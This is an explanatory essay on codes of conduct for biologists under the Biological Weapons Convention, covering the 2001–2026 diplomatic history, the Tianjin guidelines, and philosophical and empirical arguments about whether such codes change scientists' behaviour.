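# Codes of conduct for scientists: the Biological Weapons Convention initiative and the evidence on whether codes change practice

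## What codes of conduct are and why they were proposed for biologists

A code of conduct is a written statement of how members of a profession or organisation should behave. Medicine, law and engineering have had such codes since the nineteenth century, and medicine's oaths are far older, but biology mostly had none. In 2001 and 2002 governments proposed that life scientists adopt codes too, as one way to keep their work from being used in biological weapons. Member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty outlawing such weapons, have discussed the idea ever since, though support for codes grew when there was little evidence that they change what scientists do.

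### What the treaty bans and what it lacks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. The BWC, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, covers the steps before use. Its members, called States Parties, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological or toxin weapons (toxins are poisons that living things produce). They also promise to destroy any stocks they hold, to help nobody else acquire such weapons, and to enforce the ban on their own territory. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) overview *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the number of States Parties as 189.

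The treaty has fifteen articles and no list of forbidden germs. Article I covers any biological agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". In an *Introductory Note* to the treaty, the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The same work can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it grows the same bacterium to spread disease.

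In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) regard this as the treaty's great strength, because the ban covers, without amendment, technologies that nobody had imagined in 1972. The drawback they identify is that intent is very hard to prove, and states can disagree, in good or bad faith, about whether a project is permitted.

A case from September 2001 shows how wide that disagreement can be. The *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of an old Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had tried to find out whether someone could build a weapons plant from commercially available parts. Both projects used harmless stand-ins for the real agents. Officials called the work "threat assessment", which would make it protective and so permitted. Critics replied that the United States had accused other countries of running weapons programmes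 because of similar activities.

The BWC offers few ways to resolve disputes like this one. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto. The BWC has no inspectorate. According to Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, the organisation that implements the chemical weapons treaty had $32.4 million for verification in its 2023 budget, enough to pay for 162 inspections of chemical facilities among other things. The BWC had about $2.1 million that year for its meetings and a four-person support unit. In the 1990s, negotiators envisaged a body of around 250 staff making about 100 visits and inspections a year, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001. Governments have since reopened the subject, and compliance and verification were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological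 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

Inspectors might struggle to tell what a laboratory was for. Revill quotes a 1992 Dutch paper to the effect that "none of us is naive enough" to expect a sign on the door announcing a biological weapons centre. Inspectors would find freezers and fermenters and would have to infer their purpose. They would also have many laboratories to inspect. Revill cites a count of 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of biological containment, and far more at lower levels. The highest-level laboratories, including those planned or under construction, are spread over 27 countries.

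The people working on a project usually know best what it is for and what else someone might do with it, but the Biological Weapons Convention is addressed to governments. Rappert and Dando's presentation *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct* lists as one obstacle that international agreements "are not written for individuals", or words very close to that. National laws do bind individuals (Britain has had a Biological Weapons Act since 1974), but a criminal statute against making weapons gives a researcher with an honest project almost no help in deciding how to run it. A code for scientists was supposed to provide that help.

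### Dual-use research

Dual-use research, the harder case, is done for a good purpose, but its results or methods could also be used to do harm. Taken literally, the term covers a great deal of biology because, as Revill notes, much basic and applied work relies on materials, equipment and knowledge that would be just as useful to someone with hostile aims. In policy debates, people generally use the term more narrowly, for particular experiments whose potential for misuse stands out.

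Two papers did most to establish that narrower meaning. One, published in 2001, described a genetically modified mousepox virus, and the other, published in 2002, described the artificial synthesis of poliovirus. Neither came from a weapons programme, but people worried that the published findings and techniques could themselves be dangerous. The usual precautions until then had been to stop weapons programmes and lock up dangerous microbes, which did not address journal articles by scientists with respectable aims.

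In *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, the sociologist Brian Rappert (2004) pointed out that somebody has to judge whether to pursue such a line of work, and how to communicate it, while its benefits and harms are still uncertain. Even with hindsight, experts may disagree about what the researchers should have foreseen. After the mousepox paper appeared, two scientists argued in the *Journal of Virology* that the result had been predictable. Laws that settle such questions in advance are hard to write, so written guidance from within the profession looked more promising, or at least quicker.

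The negotiations on inspections failed in the summer of 2001, followed by the attacks of 11 September and then the anthrax letters in the United States. These events increased political support for codes, and within about a year both governments and scientific societies were calling for them. Rappert found that few of them had said in any detail what a code should contain or whom it was for.

### Three types of code

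Those who called for codes did not all want the same thing. According to a lecture on the treaty's history, University of Bradford's *The First Intersessional Process of the BTWC 2003–2005* (2024), when experts met to discuss codes in 2005, some understood the word to mean a legally binding text, others a set of detailed guidelines, and others a statement of ethics. Rappert (2007), in *Codes of conduct and biological weapons*, treats "code of conduct" as an umbrella term. This broad sense is the practical one, as long as the type of code is then specified, and Rappert's 2004 paper distinguishes three types.

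An aspirational code states ideals but sets no procedures or penalties. The American Society for Microbiology published one in 1985, telling microbiologists to discourage uses of their science that were "contrary to the welfare of humankind". Its members, who had long been divided over military research, could decide for themselves what that phrase covered.

An advisory code, which Rappert calls "educational/advisory", gives guidance on how to act in specific situations, again without penalties. Rappert's paper includes a draft under which scientists would try to become aware of the dual-use applications of their work, not dismiss the issue because their own intentions are good, and openly debate any disagreement about what an experiment implied. The draft is meant to prompt debate about the right issues, and it comes with a warning that it cannot generate definitive answers.

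An enforceable code carries a legal, professional or contractual penalty for breaking it. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) come close to this type. *Pathogen Security* recounts that they grew out of a conference scientists held at Asilomar, California, in 1975. They prohibit certain experiments and apply to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that takes federal money for it. A laboratory that ignores them risks losing its funding, so the funder acts as a gatekeeper, a body whose consent the researcher needs.

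In everyday speech people often call these a code of ethics, a code of conduct and a code of practice respectively, but they use the terms loosely, and a document's title is a poor guide to its type. Many documents also mix types. Rappert describes some provisions of the draft code as advisory and others as enforceable.

Most codes on this subject go further than the law. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss analysis of eight such documents, found that they repeatedly include duties to assess one's own projects for possible misuse, modify them where that reduces the risk, report risks, protect sensitive data and train others. Several of these duties concern specific laboratory habits, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, also favoured specific codes. In *The roles of codes of conduct in preventing the misuse of scientific research* (2005),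 it warned that principles broad enough for all of science tend to be "bland", and saw clear benefits in detailed codes for a particular field and audience.

### Why medicine had codes and science had few

Supporters of a code for biologists often had medicine in mind. Doctors trace their professional ethics to the Hippocratic Oath of ancient Greece. In the nineteenth century, formal codes helped doctors, lawyers and engineers persuade the public that they could largely regulate themselves. Later texts often followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code, which set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, followed the atrocities that doctors committed in the name of research during the Second World War. The World Medical Association added the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964.

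Scientists had no equivalent code, although *Science* printed a proposal for one in 1950. Rappert gives two reasons. First, many professional codes exist to manage conflicts of interest, which are obvious when a doctor has a patient or an engineer has both a client and an employer, but a laboratory scientist usually has nobody in the patient's position. Second, some people held that science was value neutral, so responsibility for a discovery fell on whoever applied it. The mousepox and poliovirus papers made that view harder to hold, though they did not refute it.

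The medical precedent is weaker evidence for codes than it might seem. In many countries, the ethical texts on human experiments came to operate alongside review boards, which examine studies before they begin and can block them. If research on patients became more humane after the Declaration of Helsinki, the cause may have been the declaration, the boards, or the public anger that led to both. Research on human subjects also involves identifiable people who can refuse consent or complain afterwards, whereas the possible victims of a misused technique are strangers, perhaps decades away, who cannot object when a biologist decides what to publish.

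### What would count as a change in practice

A code of conduct can change scientists' awareness, their stated attitudes and their institution's reputation without changing which experiments go ahead or how they are done. For example, a year after a university virology department adopts a code, its staff may be able to explain what the BWC is and what dual-use research means. They may agree, when asked, that scientists have a duty to report worrying experiments. Funders, journalists and ministers may also see the university as more responsible.

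A code changes practice when it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as redesigning an experiment, taking a proposal to a safety committee, leaving a method out of a paper, turning down a contract or reporting a colleague. This is hard to establish because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the code. If a code adds a form on misuse risks and everyone fills it in, behaviour has changed trivially, but the form matters only if it changes some decisions.

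Awareness matters because people cannot report a risk that they do not recognise. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research from countries including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine in which practising life scientists knew little about the BWC or the dual-use threats associated with their own work. Awareness is therefore probably necessary for some of the behaviour that codes are meant to produce, but it is far from the same thing as that behaviour.

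Some people want codes for reputational reasons. Among the possible audiences for a code, Rappert lists members of the public who wish to see that someone is addressing their concerns, and politicians looking for evidence that scientists are responding "(so that it need not)", where "it" is the government. A code could fully satisfy both groups without changing laboratory practice. It might even do some harm if it replaced a stronger measure.

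The number of people making biological weapons is a nearly useless measure of whether codes work, because known weapons programmes are so few and so secret that no study could detect a fall in their number and attribute it to a code. Rappert also thought that aspirational codes would "almost certainly fail to dissuade those determined to breach them". Codes have their best chance of making a difference in the ordinary decisions of well-meaning scientists, which are also common enough to study.

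When Rappert surveyed the literature in 2004, social scientists and ethicists were generally sceptical of codes without enforcement. Little was known about how well codes in science and engineering worked, and there were signs that the people they were written for rarely consulted them or even knew they existed. Several kinds of evidence are now available, some more directly about conduct than others. Diplomatic records can show what governments agreed to and what they later reported doing, but not how scientists in their laboratories behaved. A code's wording and the reasoning behind it can show whether compliance can be defined clearly enough to measure.

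Surveys measure awareness and attitudes fairly well, but for behaviour they rely on people's own accounts of what they or their colleagues do, and people have reasons to flatter themselves. Experiments are the best tool for establishing cause and effect, because the researcher randomly assigns who reads or signs a code. However, the choices participants face in experiments tend to be small and artificial, and in vignette studies participants make no real choice and only say what they would do in a briefly described situation.

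Comparisons between organisations with and without codes examine real conduct where the stakes are real, but they are prone to selection effects, because a company that adopts a strict code may already have been more careful. Case histories can show whether anyone involved in a particular decision mentioned a code, and whether a funder or editor with the power to refuse mattered more. They cannot establish how often that happens, and famous cases are seldom typical.

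## What governments agreed under the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 to 2026

Governments have discussed codes of conduct under the BWC for 25 years without adopting one. They have agreed that codes are useful, that adopting them should be voluntary, and that someone should evaluate whether they work. In 2001 they were trying to create a much more ambitious system of declarations and inspections. The United States rejected that system and, on the same day, first suggested codes as an alternative.

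### The end of the verification protocol

From 1995 a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, worked on a protocol (a supplementary treaty) that would have required countries to declare certain biological facilities and admit international visitors to them. By summer 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had cut a 343-page negotiating text full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the compromise "even with changes".

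In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley mainly argued that biology is much harder to inspect than chemistry. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can list the plants and visit each one regularly. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare a nearly random selection of their sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also thought visits would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk.

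The same day, journalists asked Mahley what the United States would do instead. His suggestions, recorded in the transcript *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), included wider membership of the treaty, stronger export controls and better public resistance to disease. He also mentioned "codes of ethics" as a lasting way to remind people that "biological weapons are not things to do". He declined to elaborate, saying some of the ideas might turn out to be bad. When a reporter observed that such measures did not rule out a protocol, Mahley agreed that they "could co-exist" with one.

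The United States was the only country at that session that did not support the protocol, according to an official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Most other governments saw no point in negotiating without the United States. The delegations could not finish a procedural report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans. Whitehair and Brugger also describe years of bitter disputes among the delegations, so the protocol might well have failed even with US support.

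### The proposals of 2001 and 2002

President Bush officially proposed a code of conduct for scientists on 1 November 2001, a few weeks after the anthrax letters. It was one of seven proposals he put to the States Parties in his *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons* (Bush, 2001). The others included strict criminal laws, a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, and national oversight of dangerous organisms. Bush called for "a code of ethical conduct that would have universal recognition", but did not say who would write it, what it would contain or what would happen to a scientist who broke it.

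The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted that the Bush administration's proposals on criminal law and United Nations investigations came from the protocol that the administration had just rejected. The idea of a code was also older than the administration. Rappert records that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson called for codes repeatedly during the 1990s, and that in 1999 the British Medical Association wanted professional codes to state explicitly that biological weapons are unacceptable.

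At the Fifth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, delegates working on national legislation drafted a passage saying that a code of conduct could commit scientists to use their knowledge for human welfare and to do nothing directed at the hostile use of germs or toxins. On the last day, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other delegations were outraged, and the conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, counts the agreed passages among the losses because the delegates did not return to them when they reconvened.

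The wording on codes reappeared in April 2002, when the British government published a Green Paper, a document that sets out proposals for discussion, with eleven possible ways of strengthening the treaty. The passage on codes, which Rappert reproduces, is nearly the same as the Geneva draft, except that it covers the welfare of animals and plants as well as humans. Britain's main addition was to say who should develop the codes. The executive summary in the Acronym Institute's *UK Green Paper on BWC, April 29* gives this task to academic and professional bodies. *After COVID-19* (Whitby, Tang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a reviewer at the time who saw benefits in an international code but complained that the Green Paper had nothing on how to develop or implement one.

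A third proposal came from a working group on terrorism that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had set up in October 2001. Its August 2002 report to the United Nations (2002) contained 31 recommendations, and number 21 encouraged scientific societies and teaching institutions to create codes of conduct. The codes would cover all weapons of mass destruction, and would aim to keep defence scientists and technical experts out of terrorism and to "restrict public access to knowledge and expertise" about such weapons. Neither Bush nor the British had asked for anything like that restriction, which would have been hard to reconcile with the ordinary publication of results. According to Rappert, the General Assembly and the Security Council still endorsed the recommendation.

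Within about ten months there were calls for a universal code, for codes written by professional bodies, and for codes that would keep some knowledge from the public. All had official backing, and it would have been difficult to write a single document that satisfied them all.

### How codes got onto the agenda

By September 2002 the United States wanted the resumed Review Conference to last a day at most and to decide only to hold another conference in 2006. Its allies objected. Tóth, now president of the conference, drafted a compromise under which States Parties would meet every year until 2006 to discuss a short list of topics. Chevrier reports that the Americans were widely said to have insisted that nobody change even a comma. Several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, disliked the draft, and some Western delegates privately wanted changes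 too. India's ambassador remarked, "Everyone in the conference is walking on eggshells". The conference accepted the text unchanged on 14 November. Chevrier thinks it did so mainly because no delegation wanted to be blamed for a second failure.

The decision, recorded in the Fifth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002), set five topics. The last, for 2005, was "the content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists". Governments were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on each topic. Experts would meet for two weeks and States Parties for one, and any conclusion would need consensus, so a single government could block it. The mandate did not provide for negotiating a code or anything else.

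Rappert recounts that in December 2002 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee urged the British government to promote an international code for scientists working with dangerous pathogens rather than wait for the 2005 meetings. Ministers replied that they would start work in 2003. In November 2003, another Commons committee wanted research councils and learned societies to enforce an ethical code by denying grants or membership. The government called this an interesting proposal and said it was consulting researchers on whether such a code was "likely to deliver". Britain was by then preparing to chair the 2005 meetings.

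### Were codes a substitute for verification?

This history can easily be read as one in which codes of conduct replaced verification. The United States refused inspections, suggested codes the same afternoon, and then secured a programme of meetings that included codes and left out verification. Chevrier found that all the meetings' topics came from a list that an American official, John Bolton, had presented in 2001. The Acronym Institute (2002) described the British Green Paper, too, as a way to pursue reform without needing a protocol.

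*Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology*, a September 2002 editorial in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, the journal of a Harvard and Sussex research programme on chemical and biological weapons, welcomed better codes as a supporting measure. But it warned that even if 99 per cent of the world's biologists obeyed strict new codes, the remaining one per cent could still cause havoc if they worked in large state weapons programmes. The most advanced programmes of the twentieth century had belonged to states, notably Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, states need declarations, visits and challenge inspections, and pursuing other goals at the expense of these would be counter-productive.

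That argument seems right about what codes can do, and a code also gives governments no information about what is happening inside another country's laboratories. But substitution only partly explains what happened. The United States had already created a gap in the agenda, which codes then filled. Mahley's objections to the protocol had nothing to do with codes, which were one item on his list and one of seven on Bush's, and there is no sign that any government gave up on inspections because it expected codes to replace them. Some supporters of codes, including those who wrote the editorial, also wanted verification.

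The other reading is that codes were a measure on which governments could still agree. Chevrier expected this, and thought the 2005 topic looked "relatively simple and straightforward" compared with those for 2003 and 2004. If so, governments should have been able to agree on something substantial in 2005.

### The experts' meeting of June 2005

Experts met in Geneva from 13 to 24 June 2005 under the British ambassador John Freeman. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts*, Freeman (2005) reports that representatives of 82 of the 155 States Parties attended, along with eight intergovernmental organisations, 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies and 16 other non-governmental organisations. Governments did not have all the relevant expertise, so he had invited outsiders as "Guests of the Meeting", including the American Society for Microbiology,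 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the World Medical Association. Freeman also stated that nobody aimed or expected to devise, negotiate or adopt a code that year.

Governments submitted 35 working papers on the subject, by Whitby and colleagues' count. Four countries wrote 21 of them, with seven from Canada, six from Germany, and four each from Australia and Britain. The United States gave a long presentation on existing codes. It argued for them partly on the grounds that a government cannot oversee every scientist and every experiment in the country. Mahley had made a similar point about inspectors in 2001.

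Some papers were sceptical, including one from Canada on the possible weaknesses of codes. Canada warned that a code will fail if people ignore it, and that individuals can decide not to follow it "with no perceptible consequences to them". It considered this a key problem with virtually all codes that lack sanctions, and added that even a code with financial, professional or legal backing could fail if it was badly constructed.

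Australia reported that many of its scientists in dual-use fields never considered that their work might help a weapons programme. It saw codes as an important step towards changing this, but said that "it is not enough simply to put such Codes in place", because scientists also had to learn that the codes existed and why they mattered. Russia made a similar point later in the year. The first element it listed for a code was that scientists should be well informed about the laws against biological weapons and apply them in their work.

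States Parties disagreed mainly over who should write codes and whether anyone should enforce them. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Tackles Codes of Conduct* (2005) reports that they rejected as impractical a single enforceable code for all relevant scientists and laboratories. Several doubted the need for anything beyond education, since a code could not prevent deliberate misuse. Others wanted scientific societies to write their own codes. Australia argued that scientists would then feel a "sense of ownership" and could adapt the text to their field and their country's laws. This approach is likely to produce uneven standards, with demanding codes in some fields and weak ones or none in others.

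Participants also disagreed about whom a code should cover. According to the UN Information Service's *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2005), a code that applied only to scientists would miss the managers, technicians, transport staff and decision makers who also affect what happens to dangerous material. They also discussed whistle-blowers, since a duty to report colleagues could require people to risk their jobs.

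After this meeting, little remained of the strongest form of Bush's proposal, a single code that every scientist would have to obey. Shared principles might still have won "universal recognition", and the experts mostly agreed on principles. They wanted codes to uphold the BWC, complement national laws and balance scientific freedom against the risk of misuse.

### What Freeman collected and what governments kept

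In November 2005 Freeman circulated a paper that organised the experts' suggestions for the governments to consider. Every item in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005) is something that somebody "suggested", so the document shows how far a code might have gone but not what most governments wanted.

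Under these suggestions, a code would require individuals to refuse to take part in weapons work and to take active steps to stop it. They would have to investigate the foreseeable consequences of a project before starting, and keep looking for unexpected implications as the data came in. They would report abuses to a named contact point. The code would protect people who reported concerns and the rights of those accused. It would also include a procedure for deciding whether someone had breached it, and "appropriate sanctions" if they had. Employers could write the code into conditions of employment, and funders could write it into their contracts.

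Not all the suggestions were easy to combine. One was that codes should look at the intent and potential of research "rather than attempting to define permissible or forbidden experiments", while another was that they should refer specifically to risky work, such as making microbes more virulent or drug resistant, changing which hosts they infect, or synthesising pathogens. A code could do both by naming the areas that deserve extra thought without banning anything, but someone would have had to work out the details. The paper also envisaged three layers, with universal norms at the top, more detailed codes from scientific bodies in the middle, and operational codes for individual institutions at the bottom.

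Eighty-seven States Parties met from 5 to 9 December. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*, their final report had less detail than Freeman's proposal and no longer specifically encouraged governments to implement codes actively. It described codes as something for scientists to adopt voluntarily, alongside national laws and other government measures.

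The meeting's spokesman, Richard Lennane, said that many countries, particularly developing ones, had argued that "there should be less detail in a consensus document". China's delegate, Hu Xiaodi, wanted countries to develop their own codes, to reflect "different levels of economic and scientific development". The number of scientific societies in biology was also a practical obstacle. The organisation that implements the chemical weapons treaty could work with one international union of chemists, whereas biology has many fields, each with several societies.

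Governments agreed on five tests of a good code, listed in UN Geneva's press release *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005). A code should be compatible with national law and help to implement the treaty. It should be simple and clear to scientists and the wider public, useful for guiding decisions, and sufficiently broad in scope. It should also be "regularly reviewed, evaluated for effectiveness, and revised as necessary". None of the tests covers reporting channels, protection for whistle-blowers or sanctions. A code consisting of a few clear, lawful general statements could pass the first four, depending on how much guidance one expects from it.

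The fifth test is more demanding, and it was taken almost word for word from Freeman's paper. But the governments did not say who should carry out the evaluations, by when, or what would count as effective. A professional society that published a code and never reviewed it would have failed the test, but nobody was assigned to check.

There is little sign that anyone took up the test. Whitby and colleagues, who strongly favour a code, reviewed nearly two decades of these debates in 2020 and described no evaluation of whether a biosecurity code had changed what scientists did. The closest work they described was a 2018 review of research on safety, security and responsible conduct in the life sciences, which found "limited information about specific indicators or metrics" and about whether training and similar interventions work. An international working group later drafted a questionnaire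 that laboratories could use to assess their own culture. Staff rate, among other things, how far they agree that they would report a violation of the treaty. The answers would give a laboratory a baseline, but they are self-reported and do not isolate the effect of a code.

### From a year's topic to a sub-item

In 2006, the Sixth Review Conference recognised the importance of codes "in raising awareness" and called on States Parties to support and encourage their development, promulgation and adoption. This restored some of the encouragement that governments had removed in December 2005, but for a narrower purpose. Freeman's paper had also included suggestions about refusing work, reporting abuse and punishing breaches, whereas the 2006 text presents codes mainly as a way to inform people.

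Codes returned to the programme in 2008 as part of a wider topic that included oversight, education and awareness-raising. States Parties submitted eight working papers, compared with 35 in 2005. Whitby and colleagues regard the Dutch paper as the most significant. The Netherlands had produced a national biosecurity code and told the meeting that the code's main aim was "a contribution to awareness raising". The paper also adopted Rappert's distinction between three types of code, which would have helped delegates in 2005.

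Australia and the Netherlands disagreed about whether education had to come before a code. A code can hardly inform scientists who have never heard of it, so someone has to teach them about it first. The Dutch code mentioned the need for education but did not require any to be in place. Whitby and colleagues argue that the Dutch approach directly contradicted Australia's position of three years earlier. That seems too strong, because Australia had also considered codes an important step in raising awareness and objected only to stopping there.

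By the Seventh Review Conference in 2011, education had become a more prominent subject than codes. Eleven countries, including Australia, Japan, Kenya, Ukraine and the United States, submitted a joint paper on teaching life scientists about the treaty. Codes had occupied three weeks of meetings and the whole year's programme in 2005, but in the programme that followed the 2011 conference they were one entry under a standing agenda item on science and technology. The entry covered "voluntary codes of conduct and other measures to encourage responsible conduct", so the word "voluntary" was now part of the topic.

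### China's proposal and the Tianjin guidelines

China revived the subject in December 2015 by proposing that States Parties develop a template for a code for biological scientists. Ten years earlier it had argued for developing codes nationally, and a template could fit that position because each country would adapt it. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a draft with nine elements, including ethics, legal limits, research integrity and international exchange, and asked the Eighth Review Conference to discuss it. Britain and Ukraine meanwhile pressed for stronger language on education.

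In 2018 China hosted a conference on the draft in Tianjin, with 28 experts from 14 countries, six from international organisations and a large Chinese delegation. The revised version, which China and Pakistan presented in Geneva that summer as a "model code", added elements on education and awareness. Whitby and colleagues see this as an important change because it brought the draft closer to what Australia and others had been saying since 2005. China and Pakistan now also wanted the Ninth Review Conference, then due in 2021, to approve the model code and authorise work to promote it.

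The chair of the 2018 experts' meeting on science and technology identified risk assessment and a voluntary code as the two subjects offering "the best prospect for an agreed outcome" at the Review Conference. This is probably the clearest support in the diplomatic record for the view that codes were a subject on which governments could agree.

The work then passed from diplomats to scientific organisations. During 2021 a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, rewrote the text. The InterAcademy Partnership says that the organisers took comments from scientists and governance experts in more than 20 countries on six continents. The new text, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, sets out ten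 broad principles from which institutions can write or amend their own codes. It is guidance for people writing codes rather than a model code, so it requires less of governments and leaves more to each institution.

The academies' network endorsed the guidelines, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology circulated them to its members. Supporters then also wanted the States Parties to endorse them. Their precedent was the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which were backed by the organisation that implements the chemical weapons treaty. The InterAcademy Partnership said that chemists' associations had taken up the Hague guidelines and used them in training partly because of that backing.

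In April 2022 China and Pakistan put the request in writing, with Brazil as co-sponsor. *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022) asked the Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage everyone concerned to use elements of them voluntarily. It also asked the conference to have States Parties share their experience of disseminating the guidelines and report the results to the Tenth Review Conference. Neither request would have obliged any government or scientist to adopt a code. The reports would have covered how widely the guidelines had spread, so even if the conference had agreed to both requests, it would not have arranged the evaluation of effectiveness that governments had called for in 2005.

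The Ninth Review Conference met in November and December 2022 and ended without endorsing the guidelines. These conferences work by consensus, so one delegation can block a sentence that all the others would accept, and it may do so because it objects to the sponsor or to an unrelated part of the deal. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how many governments disliked the text. It does count against the hope that codes would be an easy point of agreement. Governments had readily agreed that codes in general are a good thing, but they did not endorse this particular set of principles, even though the principles were voluntary and the world's science academies already supported them.

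The guidelines do not depend on the treaty, and any university or academy can still use them. Endorsement would have given the academies a stronger argument with ministries and universities that had never heard of the guidelines, and it might have kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda.

### The current working group

After the 2022 conference, a working group took over the main effort to strengthen the treaty, and it must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. According to NTI, the group is to make recommendations in seven areas: international cooperation, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance and preparedness, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The list includes verification, which the United States had kept off the programme in 2002. Codes of conduct have no area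 of their own, so they can come up only within a broader one, most naturally scientific developments, where governments placed them in 2011, or national implementation.

At the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegations moved into smaller consultations and made the most progress on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology. They narrowed their differences over its reporting schedule, its annual reports to States Parties and the compilations it would prepare for Review Conferences. Governments could eventually use such a standing mechanism to discuss codes regularly, and perhaps to carry out the evaluation that has been missing since 2005.

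Governments remain deeply divided over transfer controls. Some want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers that might help someone build a weapon. The working group's chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, dealt with the same dispute in 2001 as a facilitator at the Fifth Review Conference. He proposed a forum for discussing the treaty's article on peaceful cooperation, but that proposal and the others were lost when the conference broke down. When the working group's last session opens on 7 December 2026, it will have five days of negotiation left to finish its report.

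## How a code is supposed to work, and what existing texts allow

Governments settled for voluntary codes in 2005. According to a draft before the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2005), codes should make scientists aware of the treaty and of the risks in their work, build a culture of responsibility, and increase public confidence. They should also help people meet their legal and professional obligations, and extend responsibility for the treaty "to the level of the individual". It takes further reasoning to see how a written text could achieve these aims.

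Suppose a virologist is planning an experiment that might, as a side effect, make a virus better at evading vaccines. She can go ahead, redesign the experiment, take it to a safety committee or drop it. A code matters here only if it changes which of these she does. It might give her information she lacked, or show her what her colleagues expect. It might protect her if she refuses to do something or reports someone, or provide grounds for a penalty she wants to avoid. It might also have shaped what a lecturer taught her ten years earlier.

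### Information and reminders

A virologist may not know what the treaty prohibits or whom to ask about a worrying result, and a code can tell her. Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, describes a less obvious case, in which people know the rule but have never recognized that their own conduct breaks it. Her example is a professor who regularly makes passes at students without thinking of it as a breach of professional responsibility. A code that explicitly describes the behaviour makes this harder for him to ignore. The equivalent in biology would be someone who thinks of a project as vaccine research without considering that it is also a method for defeating vaccines.

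A code only works if its wording is specific. The American Medical Association's principles used to condemn "sexual misconduct" without defining it. Lichtenberg points out that each doctor could therefore assume his own behaviour did not count. A later version states that any sexual contact with a current patient is misconduct.

Specific wording causes its own problems, which Lichtenberg describes as a trilemma. If a provision is obvious, nobody learns anything from it. If it is controversial, people ask what right anyone has to impose it. If it is vague, somebody has to interpret it, and the interpretation will be either obvious or controversial.

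In 2004, Canada passed a law to implement the BWC, with up to ten years in prison for weapons work. Canada's *The Overlap Between Codes of Conduct and Legislation* (2005) considers what a code could add. Canada worried that a code merely repeating the law might make people less receptive to other, more useful codes. In its traffic-light analogy, the law is the red light, and green means that research may proceed under the normal rules of good laboratory practice. A code is the amber light, a warning about conduct that is legal but borderline, such as passing on dangerous know-how irresponsibly or taking on a project whose identifiable risks clearly outweigh its benefits. Canada thought it impractical to legislate for all of this and feared that trying would stifle innovation.

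The amber zone certainly exists, and most dual-use decisions probably fall into it. But the traffic-light analogy makes codes look slightly more effective than they are, because every driver at a junction can see the light, whereas a code warns only scientists who have read it and recognise their own project in it.

### Whether good people need a code and bad people heed one

The philosopher John Ladd rejected the idea of a code of ethics. In his view, ethics presumes that people are autonomous moral agents, so principles that an organisation imposes on its members may be rules, but they are not ethics. Rappert cites Ladd for the related point that nobody can settle ethical questions by decree before they arise. Critics often raise a blunter objection alongside Ladd's, that good people do not need a code and bad people will ignore it.

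Lichtenberg replies to Ladd that if the word "ethics" is the problem, we can say "code of conduct" instead and lose nothing. A code infringes autonomy, but so do laws against murder, and nobody thinks they should be repealed for that reason. For most purposes we care mainly about what people do and only secondarily about why. A code creates a presumption in favour of complying but doesn't require blind obedience, and someone who disagrees with an important provision can refuse openly and explain why.

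She answers that the blunter objection rests on two false assumptions, that a person of good character always finds it easy to work out what is right and that people divide neatly into the virtuous and the rest. Most people would never do anything grossly immoral, but they stray when the temptation is significant, when doing the right thing requires sacrifice, and when the harm to others seems slight. The virologist is in much the same position, because a striking paper would help her career next year, while the harm is improbable and would fall on strangers.

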